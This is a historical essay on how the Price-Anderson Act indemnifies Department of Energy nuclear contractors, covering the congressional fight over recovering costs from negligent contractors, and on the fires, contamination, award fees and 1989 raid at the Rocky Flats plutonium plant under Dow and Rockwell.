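The bills DuPont was watching before it left Savannah River would have amended the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law under which the government pays for nuclear accidents at its contractors' sites. Almost nobody in Congress wanted the Act to expire as scheduled in August 1987, but many members wanted the government to recover its money from contractors whose negligence had caused an accident. They lost, and Congress created fines and criminal penalties instead.

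The most detailed account of that fight is *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), which traces the drafts and votes. Omer Brown, a Washington lawyer, took part in the fight as counsel to the contractors' coordinating committee in the 1980s, and he wrote the history for a later contractors' group. The votes are public record, but Brown also calls one of them "a very significant victory for DOE and its contractors" and concludes that the system has worked well, which the critics dispute.

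### From wartime promises to a statute

The Manhattan Project's indemnities for its contractors were limited. Federal law forbids officials to promise money that Congress has not appropriated, so most of the indemnities applied only while funds were available. Charles Weaver, a Westinghouse vice president, told Congress in 1956 that his company's indemnities had this condition, did not cover claims that arose after the work ended, and did not protect its suppliers. A president could waive the funding rule for a particular contract, as Truman did for DuPont at Savannah River in 1950. Some contracts also withdrew protection if the contractor's managers acted in bad faith or with willful misconduct, though Brown says these exceptions were often ill-defined.

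In 1956 Congress was writing a law to bring private companies into nuclear power. The early drafts left out the AEC's own contractors because the AEC thought it could already protect them. Westinghouse and General Electric asked Congress to include the contractors. Ambrose Kelly, a lawyer for a group of insurers, also argued for including them, but on the grounds that people living near an AEC plant had little protection either. They could sue the government only under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which bars suits over officials' discretionary decisions.

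President Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. It allowed the AEC to promise up to $500 million per accident before Congress had appropriated the money. James Ramey, the executive director of the congressional committee behind the Act, had proposed that figure as a compromise between companies that wanted no limit and members of Congress who wanted no indemnity. The Act made no exception for bad faith or willful misconduct, so on this point it protected contractors more fully than some earlier contracts had.

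### What the Act covers

The Act covers "public liability", meaning legal liability to others for a nuclear incident or, since 1988, a precautionary evacuation. A nuclear incident is an event in which the hazardous properties of nuclear material injure, sicken or kill people, or damage property or make it unusable. The government does not pay workers' compensation claims, claims arising from an act of war, or claims for the contractor's own property if it was part of the activity that went wrong. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) reads these exclusions narrowly and, for example, does not count sabotage or terrorism as war.

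The DOE signs the agreement with its contractor, but for accidents in the United States the coverage extends to anyone who might be liable. That includes subcontractors, the maker of a faulty valve, and people who have never dealt with the DOE. In 1957 Congress discussed the example of an airline whose badly maintained plane crashes into a reactor. Victims can therefore claim against one fund without first working out whom to blame. The coverage applies even if the person at fault was grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

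Courts have disagreed about how broadly to read the Act's definition of a nuclear incident. *Price-Anderson Act Reauthorization* (Guttman 2002) describes two rulings on Cold War radiation experiments on patients. A federal court in Cincinnati held that the Act did not apply because nobody had released radiation by accident. A court in Massachusetts rejected that test and asked whether the government had agreed to indemnify the activity. Another court applied the Act to watches that leaked tritium.

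State law mostly decides who is liable and for what, but the Act overrides it in a few places. If the DOE declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning an accident that does substantial damage outside the site, defendants can no longer argue that the victim was also careless, that the victim accepted the risk, or that the claim missed a short state deadline. Victims then have to prove only that they suffered losses and that the accident caused them.

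That second requirement is often the hardest part of a radiation case, because a cancer may appear decades after the exposure and looks like any other cancer. Reitze and Rowe (1987), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, therefore thought the waiver was worth little to most victims. The waiver is also hard to trigger. Even the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania, in which part of the reactor core melted, did not qualify, because little radiation escaped.

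The Act also limits the total that courts can award for one accident. The limit at DOE sites stayed at $500 million for three decades while consumer prices, by Reitze and Rowe's figures, nearly quadrupled. Congress raised it to about $7.3 billion in 1988 and to $10 billion in 2005, with an adjustment for inflation every five years. The 2018 adjustment brought it to $13.7 billion. Prices rose by roughly a fifth over the next five years, which implies a limit of about $16.5 billion from 2023. If the damage exceeds the limit, the president must send Congress a compensation plan, and Congress has promised to do whatever it thinks necessary. A contractor therefore pays nothing, however large the accident, because the government pays damages up to the limit and the courts cannot award more.

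### How power plants differ

The same Act covers commercial power plants on quite different terms. Each plant's owner must buy as much liability insurance as the market offers, which was $160 million in 1987 and $450 million in 2021. If an accident costs more than that, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute. Before 1988, each owner owed at most $5 million per reactor. By 2021 the maximum was about $138 million, and with 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together came to about $13.5 billion. Reitze and Rowe criticized the contributions as a premium that nobody pays until after the disaster. Still, the money comes from the industry, and each owner has a financial reason to care how its competitors run their reactors.

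The Department of Energy (DOE) does not require its contractors to buy nuclear insurance, and they probably could not get it. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that insures nuclear power plants, has repeatedly declined to cover existing DOE sites, citing their history of contamination and lawsuits. In the late 1990s it estimated that it would offer at most $200 million in cover, about two percent of the limit at the time. DOE argues that paying claims as they arise is cheaper than reimbursing contractors for premiums. It is probably right about the cost, but it also went without an insurer that had its own money at risk and therefore a reason to inspect the plants.

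Power companies also stand to lose their own property. By 1987, insurers had paid third parties about $41 million for the Three Mile Island accident, while the cost of cleaning up the plant was approaching $1 billion. Reitze and Rowe thought a power company had strong reasons to be careful even with its liability limited, because it had so much invested in the plant. A weapons contractor had almost nothing invested, so indemnity removed a larger share of its reasons to be careful.

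The difference is greater for punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. Since 1988 the Act has barred them wherever the government would have to pay, because Congress reasoned that taxpayers should not bear someone else's punishment. Congress could instead have required contractors to pay such awards themselves, as some courts have said power companies can be required to do. Guttman, who had represented nuclear weapons workers, asked why DOE contractors should be the exception.

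### Public Law 85-804

A second statute, Public Law 85-804, allows defense-related agencies to indemnify contractors for "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks". Congress passed it in 1958, after deciding not to include the Defense Department's contractors in the Price-Anderson Act. It can also cover non-nuclear work, but the agency must find that the indemnity would help national defense. The DOE has used it for jobs abroad that the Price-Anderson Act does not cover, including Project Sapphire, the 1994 operation to remove weapons-grade uranium from Kazakhstan.

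Contractors like it much less. Agencies decide case by case whether to grant it, and a company can apply only after it has won the contract. Coverage does not automatically extend to subcontractors. Victims get no special court procedures, and defendants keep all their usual defenses.

The law's standard indemnity clause also contains an exception for misconduct, but it applies only if the contractor's principal officials acted with willful misconduct or in bad faith. Even then, it withdraws protection only for damage to the contractor's own property and for certain claims by the government. The government still covers what the contractor owes to injured members of the public, and the clause expressly exempts the contractor from repaying that money. The exception is therefore much narrower than the Department of Energy's description of it as an exclusion for gross negligence and willful misconduct.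 Guttman was right that defense contractors are "not completely off the hook" for misconduct, but the clause leaves them with little liability for it.

### The campaign to make contractors pay

In June 1985 Keiki Kehoe of the Environmental Policy Institute, speaking for several environmental groups, proposed to a House committee that the DOE compensate the public in full for any accident. The DOE could keep indemnifying its contractors, but if a contractor's negligence had caused the accident, it would have to sue the contractor to recover the money. This right of recovery is called subrogation. A car insurer uses it when it pays for a customer's repairs and then bills the driver who caused the crash.

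Brown objects that an insurer can recover its payments from other people but not from its own customer, which here was the contractor. Letting the government recover from contractors would have left them insuring themselves. The objection is fair for ordinary carelessness, which people buy liability insurance to cover, but weaker for deliberate misconduct, which liability policies commonly exclude.

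Howard Metzenbaum, a Democratic senator from Ohio, took up the cause the same month. His state had just had a serious incident at a commercial reactor near Toledo and a scandal at Fernald, a DOE uranium plant near Cincinnati. He told a Senate hearing that all signs indicated that the Act did not encourage operators to do everything they could for safety. He wanted contractors to be liable for their own negligence and their executives to face prosecution for gross negligence.

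Morris Udall, who chaired the House Interior Committee, was sympathetic, but he repeatedly narrowed his proposal. In a July draft memorandum, he suggested allowing recovery from contractors that were "negligent or grossly negligent". By October 22 he had limited this to grossly negligent contractors. Two days later he circulated a bill that required "willful or wanton conduct" by a director or executive officer.

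That October, James Vaughan, the acting head of the DOE's nuclear energy office, told senators that the department "would not object" to recovery for gross negligence or willful misconduct. The contractors began to lobby hard against the idea the same month. They argued that courts could not reliably tell one degree of negligence from another, so every accident would lead to more litigation. They also argued that contractors and suppliers would go back to blaming one another, which the blanket coverage had prevented. In February 1986 the DOE reversed itself and told a House committee that "legally imprecise terms" such as gross negligence might drive contractors away.

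The main votes went as follows.

| Date | Body | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1985 | House Interior subcommittee | Recovery for simple negligence | Lost, 10–16 |
| March 1986 | Senate Energy Committee | Metzenbaum's recovery amendment | Lost, 3–12 |
| July 8, 1987 | House Energy Committee | Civil penalties and recovery | Lost on a tie, 21–21 |
| July 29, 1987 | Full House | Civil penalties and recovery | Lost, 193–226 |
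| March 16, 1988 | Full Senate | Civil and criminal penalties | Passed, 94–0 |
| March 16, 1988 | Full Senate | Metzenbaum's recovery amendment | Lost, 41–53 |

### From recovery to fines

Congress began to consider fines as a substitute for recovering money from contractors. In April 1986, a month after defeating Metzenbaum's proposal, the Senate Energy Committee approved a penalty of up to $10 million for accidents caused by gross negligence or willful misconduct. No bill reached the floor of either house that year.

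Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, the committee's new chairman, went further in April 1987. His amendment allowed fines of up to $10 million for a nuclear incident, with no need to show gross negligence, and the committee passed it 15 to 2. Contractors wrote to protest that the fines were out of proportion to contracts that earned them little or nothing, and would turn a working partnership into an adversarial one. Several said they might stop working for the DOE. Brown's source for the letters is a 1989 article by Dan Berkovitz in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*. On May 5 the energy secretary, John Herrington, warned that he would recommend a presidential veto if the bill included recovery or "severe" penalties.

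When the committee met again on May 20, Johnston said it might have acted "improvidently", because he had not known what profits the contractors made. The committee adopted milder penalties and narrowly rejected an attempt to restore the $10 million fine. The two senators from New Mexico, home of Los Alamos and Sandia, got seven contractors at nine named laboratories exempted from the fines. Metzenbaum cast the only vote against the bill.

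In the House, supporters of recovery included the chairmen of the Interior and Energy committees and the majority leader, Thomas Foley. Five members of the Energy Committee wrote that holding a company harmless for gross negligence or willful disregard of public safety was bad policy. Philip Sharp, a subcommittee chairman, complained that the DOE and its contractors would not accept any compromise. Their position prevailed on the House floor, though a switch of 17 votes would have changed the result.

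The Act's authority for new contracts then ran out on August 1, which partly tested the contractors' threats. The University of California's contracts for Los Alamos, Livermore and Berkeley were due to expire at the end of September, and it signed new ones with only Public Law 85-804 to protect it. The operators of the Nevada Test Site and Brookhaven did the same. General Electric refused to take on a nuclear power project on those terms, and DuPont announced that October that it would leave Savannah River.

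Some congressional staff pointed out that the university, a major contractor, had been willing to work with less protection. However, its alternative was to see three laboratories close, and it still had an indemnity. The lapse showed that some contractors would accept weaker coverage, but not that they would work without any.

Metzenbaum threatened to filibuster until Johnston agreed to put the committee's penalties into the Senate bill. The Senate adopted them unanimously in March 1988. The same day, it rejected the recovery amendment for the last time, even though Dale Bumpers of Arkansas had weakened it by capping what a contractor could owe at its award fee. Probe International's *Act limiting nuclear liability heads for home strait* (1988) reported that industry, environmentalists and congressional staff now regarded the Act's renewal as inevitable. President Reagan signed the bill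 on August 20.

The new law allowed the DOE to fine contractors up to $100,000 a day for breaking its nuclear safety rules. Individual managers and employees could go to prison for up to two years if they knowingly and willfully broke the rules in a way that caused a nuclear incident, or would have caused one if nobody had noticed. The laboratories on the exempt list, including Los Alamos and Livermore, were exempt from the fines but not from the criminal penalties. The law also benefited contractors by requiring the DOE to provide indemnity coverage, which had been discretionary, in every contract that carried a nuclear risk.

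### Fines compared with recovery

The fines may deter a contractor more than having to pay for a disaster would. In the hypothetical plant described earlier, a contractor that would lose $3 million in fees by stopping to fix a fault had reason to stop only if an accident would cost it more than $300 million. The last version of Metzenbaum's amendment limited recovery to the award fee, which would have been far less than that.

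A daily fine does not depend on an accident. If the fault breaks a safety rule and an inspector is certain to find it, the contractor loses $3 million in 30 days. If the chance of detection is only one in three, the expected fine reaches $3 million after 90 days. This deterrent works only if the DOE writes clear rules, looks for violations and imposes the fines. The department did not publish its procedures for doing so until 1993.

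Full recovery, with no limit tied to the fee, would have been a much greater threat to a large company. The threat would still have depended on whether the government would sue a contractor it needed, perhaps over a hazard its own officials had known about.

### Whether indemnity dulls care

The contractors have always denied that indemnity makes them careless. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group's *Response to U.S. Department of Energy Notice of Inquiry* (2021) states that there is "no evidence" that it does. The claim is equally hard to prove or disprove, because the other major contractors, like DuPont, have always had an indemnity.

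Brown points out that the government paid out little over more than sixty years, with only two large settlements. But low payouts are weak evidence that these sites were safe, because victims had to prove what had caused their illnesses, and the contractors and the government often held the only records. ACHRE, the presidential committee on radiation experiments, where Guttman was executive director, found that the AEC and its contractors had hidden risks to avoid liability and embarrassment and had often failed to keep adequate exposure records.

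The Department of Energy makes the bolder claim that indemnity "enhances, rather than detracts from" contractors' motivation to work safely. Its main reason is that indemnified contractors are subject to the department's safety rules and fines. But those fines exist because Congress was unhappy with indemnity on its own, and the department opposed severe penalties in 1987. The argument may describe the system since then reasonably well, but it doesn't justify the earlier system, under which the contractors did most of the contaminating.

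In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a similar worry about power plants. It upheld the limit on their liability, reasoning that the limit would not encourage irresponsible behavior because independent regulators were responsible for safety. This reasoning does not apply to the weapons sites, because they had no independent regulator.

The department and the contractors are more convincing when they argue that, without the indemnity, well-financed companies would leave and the government would have to use its own employees or firms with too few assets to pay for an accident. Government employees might be no less careful, but their victims could be worse off. Nearly 1,200 people sued the government over fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. A trial court tried 24 of their claims and ruled for 10 of the plaintiffs, but an appeals court threw out the awards in 1987 because the Federal Tort Claims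 Act shielded the government from liability for its decisions about the tests. But victims of an indemnified contractor's accident have a defendant they can sue and a fund that can pay them.

This is a good argument for indemnity, but it does not settle the dispute over recovery. Under Kehoe's proposal, the government would have paid the victims first and pursued the contractor afterward. The proposal might still have affected victims, since a contractor that expects to repay the government has more reason to fight their claims.

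Abolishing the indemnity would not necessarily make contractors pay for damages. The Department of Energy notes that, under cost reimbursement, it might have to repay a contractor for at least some of the damages as an allowable cost of the work. Making contractors bear a loss therefore requires changing the payment rules as well as the liability rules.

### The 2005 attempt and the extension to 2065

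Supporters of recovery in the House tried again in the 2000s with a much narrower version. In 2001, Heather Wilson, a Republican from New Mexico, introduced a bill that would have allowed the attorney general to recover money only for intentional misconduct by a contractor's officers, managers or superintendents. The contractor could not owe more than its profit from the contract, and it could not charge the payment back to the DOE. The House passed energy bills with a recovery provision in 2003 and 2005, but negotiators from the two chambers dropped it from the final text both times.

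The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group says that with exclusions for gross negligence or willful misconduct, contractors would have to assume they had essentially no coverage. That might be true of an open-ended exclusion, since a jury could call almost any serious accident gross negligence, but under the 2001 bill a company could have lost at most its profit, and only if its managers had done wrong on purpose. Contractors already agree to an exception for willful misconduct when they work under Public Law 85-804, so the term cannot be too vague for them to accept.

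The 2005 law did end the nine laboratories' exemption from fines, though it limited a nonprofit contractor's fines in any year to the fees it earned that year. It also extended the DOE's power to indemnify contractors to the end of 2025. In March 2024, the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024 extended that power to December 31, 2065, without giving the government a right of recovery. In both earlier campaigns, critics had leverage because the power was about to expire and they could threaten to hold up the bill Congress needed to renew it. They will not have that leverage again until the 2065 expiry approaches.

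## Rocky Flats under Dow and Rockwell, 1952 to 1989

In the mid-1980s, while Congress was debating whether negligent contractors should repay the government, the DOE was paying Rockwell International about $9 million a year in award fees to run Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant near Denver. Rockwell had real money at stake, unlike DuPont, which had worked for a dollar. The arrangement ended with an FBI search and a guilty plea. Critics of the contractor model can find a lot of support in this case, although much of the evidence concerns the government more than the firm.

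The Rocky Flats plant stood 16 miles northwest of downtown Denver. From 1952 to 1989 it made parts for nuclear warheads, mainly the plutonium triggers that set off the explosion, and recovered plutonium from scrap and old weapons. Dow Chemical ran it until 1975, and Rockwell, an aerospace company, ran it from 1975 until the end of 1989. Both worked on cost-plus terms. Their profit depended on "subjective performance ratings", according to the Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats History* (2003).

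Fire was the everyday hazard, because chips of plutonium can ignite by themselves in air. They burn without flame or smoke until something else catches fire. Workers handled the metal in gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets with windows and built-in gloves. Fans drew air out of the gloveboxes through filters and kept the pressure inside lower than in the room, so any leak ran inward. ChemRisk's *Task 3&4 Final Draft Report* (1992), part of a study for the state of Colorado, cites a count of 623 fires between 1955 and 1974, 387 of them in the plutonium areas. Most were small, and workers did not report every one.

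### The 1957 fire

On the night of September 11, 1957, scraps from casting plutonium caught fire in a glovebox in Building 771. Two guards found the fire at about 10:10. By then the glovebox itself was burning, because it was made of Plexiglas. Firefighters tried carbon dioxide, which did nothing. They hesitated to use water because they feared a criticality, an accidental chain reaction. Water slows neutrons, as the graphite did in the Hanford reactors, so it can push k above 1 in a pile of plutonium that would be safe when dry. The burst of radiation could kill anyone nearby, though the plutonium would not explode like a bomb. At 10:37 they used water, and a minute later the fire in the room was out.

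By then the fire had spread upstairs. At 10:25 someone had ordered the exhaust fans switched to high speed to clear the smoke, and the draft fed a second fire in the filters. At 10:39 gas that had collected in the exhaust system exploded and knocked out the fans. The 620 main filters, set in a single wall, burned until two in the morning. Dow's own investigators conceded that people at the plant had known for some time that these filters could burn, but added that no other filters on the market could hold back plutonium well enough.

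Nobody measured how much plutonium went up the stack, and later estimates differ widely. *The 1969 Rocky Flats Fire* (Campbell, 2022), a fire engineer's review of both accidents, gives 4 to 25 grams. *Plutonium releases from the 1957 fire at Rocky Flats*, a 1996 journal article, estimates the release from environmental measurements made around the time of the fire. Its upper bound is 0.05 curies, less than a gram, but with an uncertainty of about a factor of a hundred.

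Paul Voillequé, who worked on a later phase of the Colorado study, instead based his estimate on the plutonium inside the building. According to *Report of December 8, 1997 Workshop* (O'Neill, 1998), he estimated that the fire involved 9 to 18 kilograms of plutonium and that the filters already held about 150 grams from earlier leaks. The size of the release then depended on how quickly the filters failed. His four scenarios gave median releases of 80, 200, 240 and 320 grams, and he considered the last scenario unrealistic.

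Campbell cites an Ohio newspaper headline from two days after the fire, "$50,000 Damage at Atomic Plant". The AEC later put the loss at about $818,000. The early figure may have been an honest mistake, but people in Denver needed other information about the fire more than they needed the cost of repairs.

Afterward the plant replaced the old filters with glass-fiber ones and arranged them in at least two stages. It kept using Plexiglas and gave little thought to sprinklers, largely for fear that water could set off an accidental nuclear chain reaction.

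### The 1969 fire

Dow quickly resumed production after accidents. One Friday morning in October 1965, a maintenance crew in Building 776/777 struck a blocked drain with a steel punch, and the sparks started a fire that lasted about a minute. About 400 people worked in the room. Measurements later showed that 25 of them had between 1 and 17 times the permitted amount of plutonium in their lungs. By Monday morning Dow had cleaned the main areas and restarted nearly all production.

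It also spent money on safety. Workers in the same building were receiving too much neutron radiation, so in 1968 a $3.5 million project surrounded the equipment with about 1.2 million pounds of shielding. The shielding, made of Plexiglas and a dense wood-fiber board called Benelex, reduced the workers' exposure. But a 1967 report had already noted that Benelex keeps burning once lit. The project also put stored plutonium inside cabinets made of the two materials, which kept the heat detectors from working.

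One of those cabinets held briquettes, 1.5-kilogram disks of pressed plutonium chips, in containers without lids. On Sunday, May 11, 1969, a briquette apparently ignited by itself and set fire to the cabinet. Campbell reports that the fire had been burning for a long time when an alarm reached the fire station at 2:27 p.m.

Long conveyors with few barriers connected the gloveboxes, and the ventilation drew the flames along them. According to Dow's reconstruction, which ChemRisk quotes, the fire moved west until smoke clogged the ventilation system serving that line. A second system then pulled the air the other way, and the fire turned east. A closed fire door diverted it into an overhead conveyor, where fresh air ignited the hot gases. From there it spread to the fabrication line.

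Carbon dioxide again failed to put out the fire. The rules allowed water only as a last resort, but the fire captain started using it within ten minutes. Firefighters could hardly see through the smoke. They would put out the flames in one spot, leave to change their air supply, and come back to find it burning as fiercely as before. They had the fire under control at about 6:40. There was no criticality, which Campbell sums up as "LUCKY". Part of the reason was that the stored plutonium was widely spaced and the water on the floor stayed shallow.

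The building contained 3,400 kilograms of plutonium. Later estimates put the release at between 0.14 and 0.9 grams. The AEC's investigators credited the roof, which held, the ventilation, most of which kept running, and the last stage of filters, which was only partly damaged. The new filters were the plant's main change after the 1957 fire, and they seem to have prevented a much worse release. But the plant had not acted on that fire's other lesson, that Plexiglas burns. Plexiglas windows supplied about half the heat in the 1969 fire, while the plutonium supplied less than five percent. Workers were still installing sprinklers on the ground floor when the fire began there.

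Drivers could see the smoke from ten miles away, but nobody at the plant called the local authorities or closed the roads during the fire. The AEC said afterward that it had no evidence of plutonium beyond the plant's boundary. The fire caused about $26 million in damage, and the country could not make triggers for several months.

With these cabinets, Dow and the AEC bought expensive protection against one hazard without checking how it affected another. It is hard to blame that on stinginess or haste. The AEC's investigators found that the plant had fire experts who gave advice "when called upon", but no central safety organization responsible for evaluating the whole. Cost reimbursement does nothing to correct this failure of attention.

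The plant then made the changes it had put off. It installed sprinklers throughout, filled gloveboxes with nitrogen so that plutonium could not ignite, put fire stops in the conveyors, and gradually removed the Plexiglas and Benelex from production areas.

### The leaking drums

The fire prompted two independent scientists, Edward Martell and Stuart Poet, to check the AEC's assurances by sampling the soil outside the fence. Martell had watched bomb tests in the Pacific as an Army radiation specialist. The two found far more plutonium than the plant's measured releases could explain and published the results in early 1970. The AEC's own scientists, P. W. Krey and E. P. Hardy, then confirmed the contamination. According to Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship's *Public Awareness and Resistance to Rocky Flats (1970-1989)*, a history by opponents of the plant, Krey and Hardy mapped about 30 square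 miles of contaminated land beyond the site. A court later used their map to decide which neighbors could join a class action against Dow and Rockwell.

Most of this plutonium had come from leaking drums of contaminated machine oil rather than from the fire. Dow had been storing the drums in an open field since 1958 because it had no way to dispose of them. It tried a centrifuge, which worked poorly, and then a still built from surplus steel equipment because of "time and funding problems". The still corroded within months. The plant had just completed a $21 million expansion, so waste disposal does not seem to have been a priority. By 1967 the field held more than 5,200 drums. Dow later estimated that they had leaked 5,000 gallons of oil containing 86 grams of plutonium, while Rockwell estimated 150 grams. After workers removed the drums, wind carried contaminated soil off the site. Dow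 finally covered the field with asphalt in November 1969.

In 1970, Dow told Colorado's health department that it had realized in 1964 that drums were leaking. In 1971, a Dow committee wrote that workers had found the first leak in July 1959 and had started adding a rust inhibitor. The Department of Energy now uses the 1959 date and says nobody admitted the leak until 1970. Dow kept adding drums to the field until January 1967. The AEC required its contractors to report accidents, but the official accident lists omitted "as found conditions", which is how the plant classified the drums. It is therefore unclear how much Dow hid from the AEC and how much the AEC never asked about.

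The DOE has since blamed the drums for 99 percent of the plutonium that left the site. That is hard to reconcile with Voillequé's estimates, because a fire that released 80 grams or more would have released about as much plutonium as the drums. RAC's *Rocky Flats Historical Public Exposures Project*, a summary of the later research for Colorado, lists the fire, the drums and routine operations among the main ways the public was exposed.

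In 1973 Colorado set a limit on plutonium in soil, then raised it tenfold within two months. The next year the AEC bought 4,550 acres around the plant, mainly downwind. The federal government then owned most of the land that exceeded the state's limit, and the state could not enforce the limit there.

In April 1973 a state official found tritium in the reservoir that supplied drinking water to the town of Broomfield. For months Dow and the AEC denied that it came from Rocky Flats. Then the AEC investigated and announced that its own Livermore laboratory had sent tritium to the plant by mistake. By then Dow had critics in Congress and among its own workers. It said it would not seek another contract, and the AEC chose Rockwell to replace it.

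### Rockwell's award fees

Rockwell inherited a plant that was more than twenty years old and never brought its problems under control. Starting in June 1986, DOE headquarters sent safety specialists to inspect three of the main buildings or groups of buildings. They produced 230 recommendations and concerns, and successive teams made the same complaints. They saw workers handling contaminated objects without surgical gloves and failing to check themselves for radiation. In October 1988, GAO reported that Rockwell considered 67 of the 230 items closed, while DOE had not closed any. Headquarters staff thought the repeated complaints showed that Rockwell lacked commitment. They also blamed DOE's regional office in Albuquerque, which supervised the plant, for not directing Rockwell properly.

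The Albuquerque office was also responsible for Rockwell's award fee. According to GAO's *DOE's Award Fees at Rocky Flats*, published in October 1989, Rockwell received $26.8 million in award fees for fiscal years 1986 to 1988, about 84 percent of the maximum. GAO found that the evaluations played down serious safety and environmental deficiencies and emphasized production more.

The scores in GAO's *Information on Award Fees Paid at Selected DOE Facilities* (1989) seem at odds with the safety record. In February 1988 the DOE was worried enough about Rocky Flats to have its own staff monitor the plant around the clock. It gave Rockwell 90.8 out of 100, or "very good", for the six months that included that February, and 91.3, or "excellent", for the next six months, which ended on September 30. On September 29 a DOE safety official and two plant employees walked into a contaminated area of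 Building 771 without respirators because drums and a toolbox hid the warning sign. The DOE ordered the building shut eight days later.

Safety had a limited effect on Rockwell's score. Safety, health and environment together had a weight of 25 to 30 percent in 1987 and 20 to 30 percent in 1988. Rockwell's safety mark fell from 87 in 1987 to about 80 in 1988, but its overall score barely changed.

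GAO's figures allow a rough estimate of how that weighting affected Rockwell's fee. Among the sites that used a 100-point scale, each extra point of overall score came with about 2.5 percent more of the available fee. At a weight of one quarter, a ten-point drop in Rockwell's 1988 marks for safety and environment would have lowered its overall score by 2.5 points and its fee by about $0.8 million. A ten-point drop in its marks for everything else, including production, would have lowered the fee by about $2.3 million.

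GAO compared Rocky Flats with five other sites. Fernald was the uranium plant in Ohio, Pantex in Texas assembled warheads, and Y-12 in Tennessee made weapons parts. The other two, the West Valley Project in New York and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, dealt with nuclear waste.

| Site | Award fees, 1987 and 1988 combined | Share of available fee, 1987 | Share of available fee, 1988 | Weight of safety and environment, 1987 | Weight of safety and environment, 1988 |
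|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernald | $3.5 million | 46.5% | 63.7% | 50% | 35% |
| Pantex | $8.1 million | 80.0% | 89.0% | 0–10% | 10% |
| Rocky Flats | $18.6 million | 81.5% | 79.7% | 25–30% | 20–30% |
| West Valley | $6.5 million | 70.7% | 77.0% | 10–15% | 15–20% |
| Waste Isolation Pilot Plant | $4.6 million | 70.9% | 84.6% | 0–15% | 10–15% |
| Y-12 | $10.0 million | 79.1% | 77.5% | 25% | 25% |

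Fernald gave safety and environment the most weight, and its contractor received the smallest share of its available fee. Pantex gave them almost no weight, and its contractor received the largest share. This is consistent with the idea that DOE could penalize contractors through the fee when it chose to, but six sites are too few to prove it, and the scandal at Fernald may explain both the heavy weight and the low marks there. A heavier weight also makes little difference if DOE grades generously. Rocky Flats gave safety more weight than most of the other sites, and its contractor still received about 80 percent of the available fee.

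Rockwell may have graded itself. Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992), a panel of citizens that later investigated the plant for two and a half years, concluded that Rockwell drafted its own evaluation every six months, with suggested grades. The DOE's plant manager adopted the draft with few changes and sent it on DOE letterhead to the Albuquerque office, which approved it. The jurors also wrote that the DOE had left environmental compliance out of the fee criteria. GAO's figures contradict that, since the DOE gave Rockwell a separate environmental mark in three of the four periods, including a 94 in two of them.

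### The raid and Rockwell's departure

On June 6, 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) searched the plant. They took 135 boxes of records there and another 49 from the DOE's offices in Albuquerque, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019). Before the search, the DOE had been turning away nearly all EPA and state inspectors since 1985, citing national security or a lack of jurisdiction.

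The dispute was about the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the federal law that requires a permit to store or treat hazardous waste. In 1983 the DOE's lawyers argued that weapons plants were entirely exempt. A federal judge in Tennessee rejected that view the next year. The DOE then argued that the law did not cover chemical waste mixed with radioactive material, but had given up most of that argument by 1987. That summer, lawyers for the DOE and Rockwell claimed that the material in thousands of drums at Rocky Flats was not waste, because someone might one day recover the plutonium in it. Another judge rejected this claim in April 1990 in *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (summarized in Environmental Law Reporter, 1990).

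After the search, Rockwell took out full-page newspaper advertisements denying that it had run the plant unsafely. On September 21, it sued the government. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Rockwell Sues U.S. Over Contract* (1989) that the company claimed its contract required it to break the waste law, and that it wanted a court to guarantee that prosecutors would not charge it over its continuing operations.

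The complaint had some merit. According to the grand jury, it was a crime to produce mixed waste that had no permitted permanent storage site, and the United States had no such site for the plant's low-level mixed waste. The contract required Rockwell to keep making triggers, and every trigger added to the waste. But Congress had allowed the president to exempt a federal plant in the interest of national security, and the DOE never asked for an exemption. Rockwell had also worked under these conditions for years and went to court only after the search.

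The DOE soon announced that EG&G would replace Rockwell as the plant's operator in January 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell Bows Out as Operator of Rocky Flats Nuclear Facility* quotes the energy secretary as saying the change was "in the best interest of both parties". According to the grand jury, however, Rockwell ended the contract after its environmental director warned the chairman that any further operation would expose the company to prosecution. In November the DOE suspended trigger production, and the plant never resumed it.

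The threat of prosecution clearly affected Rockwell. Years of inspections and complaints had changed little, but within four months of the search the company was trying to stop work or leave. The critics' account predicts that kind of response to a penalty that threatens the contractor itself. However, Rockwell left, as DuPont had, so the case doesn't show that prosecution makes a contractor run a plant better.

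### Three accounts of the blame

In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanors and agreed to pay $18.5 million, then the second-largest pollution fine ever. No individual faced charges. People who had studied the evidence for years disagreed about whether the result was fair.

Special Grand Jury 89-2 called Rockwell and the DOE "indistinguishable co-conspirators". The jurors believed that Rockwell controlled what the DOE knew and that the DOE used its legal status to keep regulators away from Rockwell. They could not indict a federal agency, but they approved charges against several companies and individuals, including government employees, and recommended closing the plant. The prosecutors settled with Rockwell instead. The foreman, Wes McKinley, later co-wrote a book that describes the outcome as "a calculated surrender", according to a High Country News review.

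A grand jury hears the prosecutors' witnesses but no defense. These jurors also based their report on what was more likely than not, a much lower standard than a criminal trial requires. They did not try to determine whether the plant had endangered anyone's health.

The prosecutors thought they could not prove the most serious allegations. The FBI had suspected Rockwell of secretly burning toxic waste in an incinerator that regulators believed was closed, and of dumping polluted water at night. But few employees cooperated, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*. The prosecutors also had evidence that Rockwell had broken worker safety rules, but Congress had exempted the DOE's plants from the federal workplace safety agency's oversight, and the DOE had not properly set up its own rules. The prosecutors said that none of the crimes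 Rockwell admitted had put anyone outside the plant in imminent danger.

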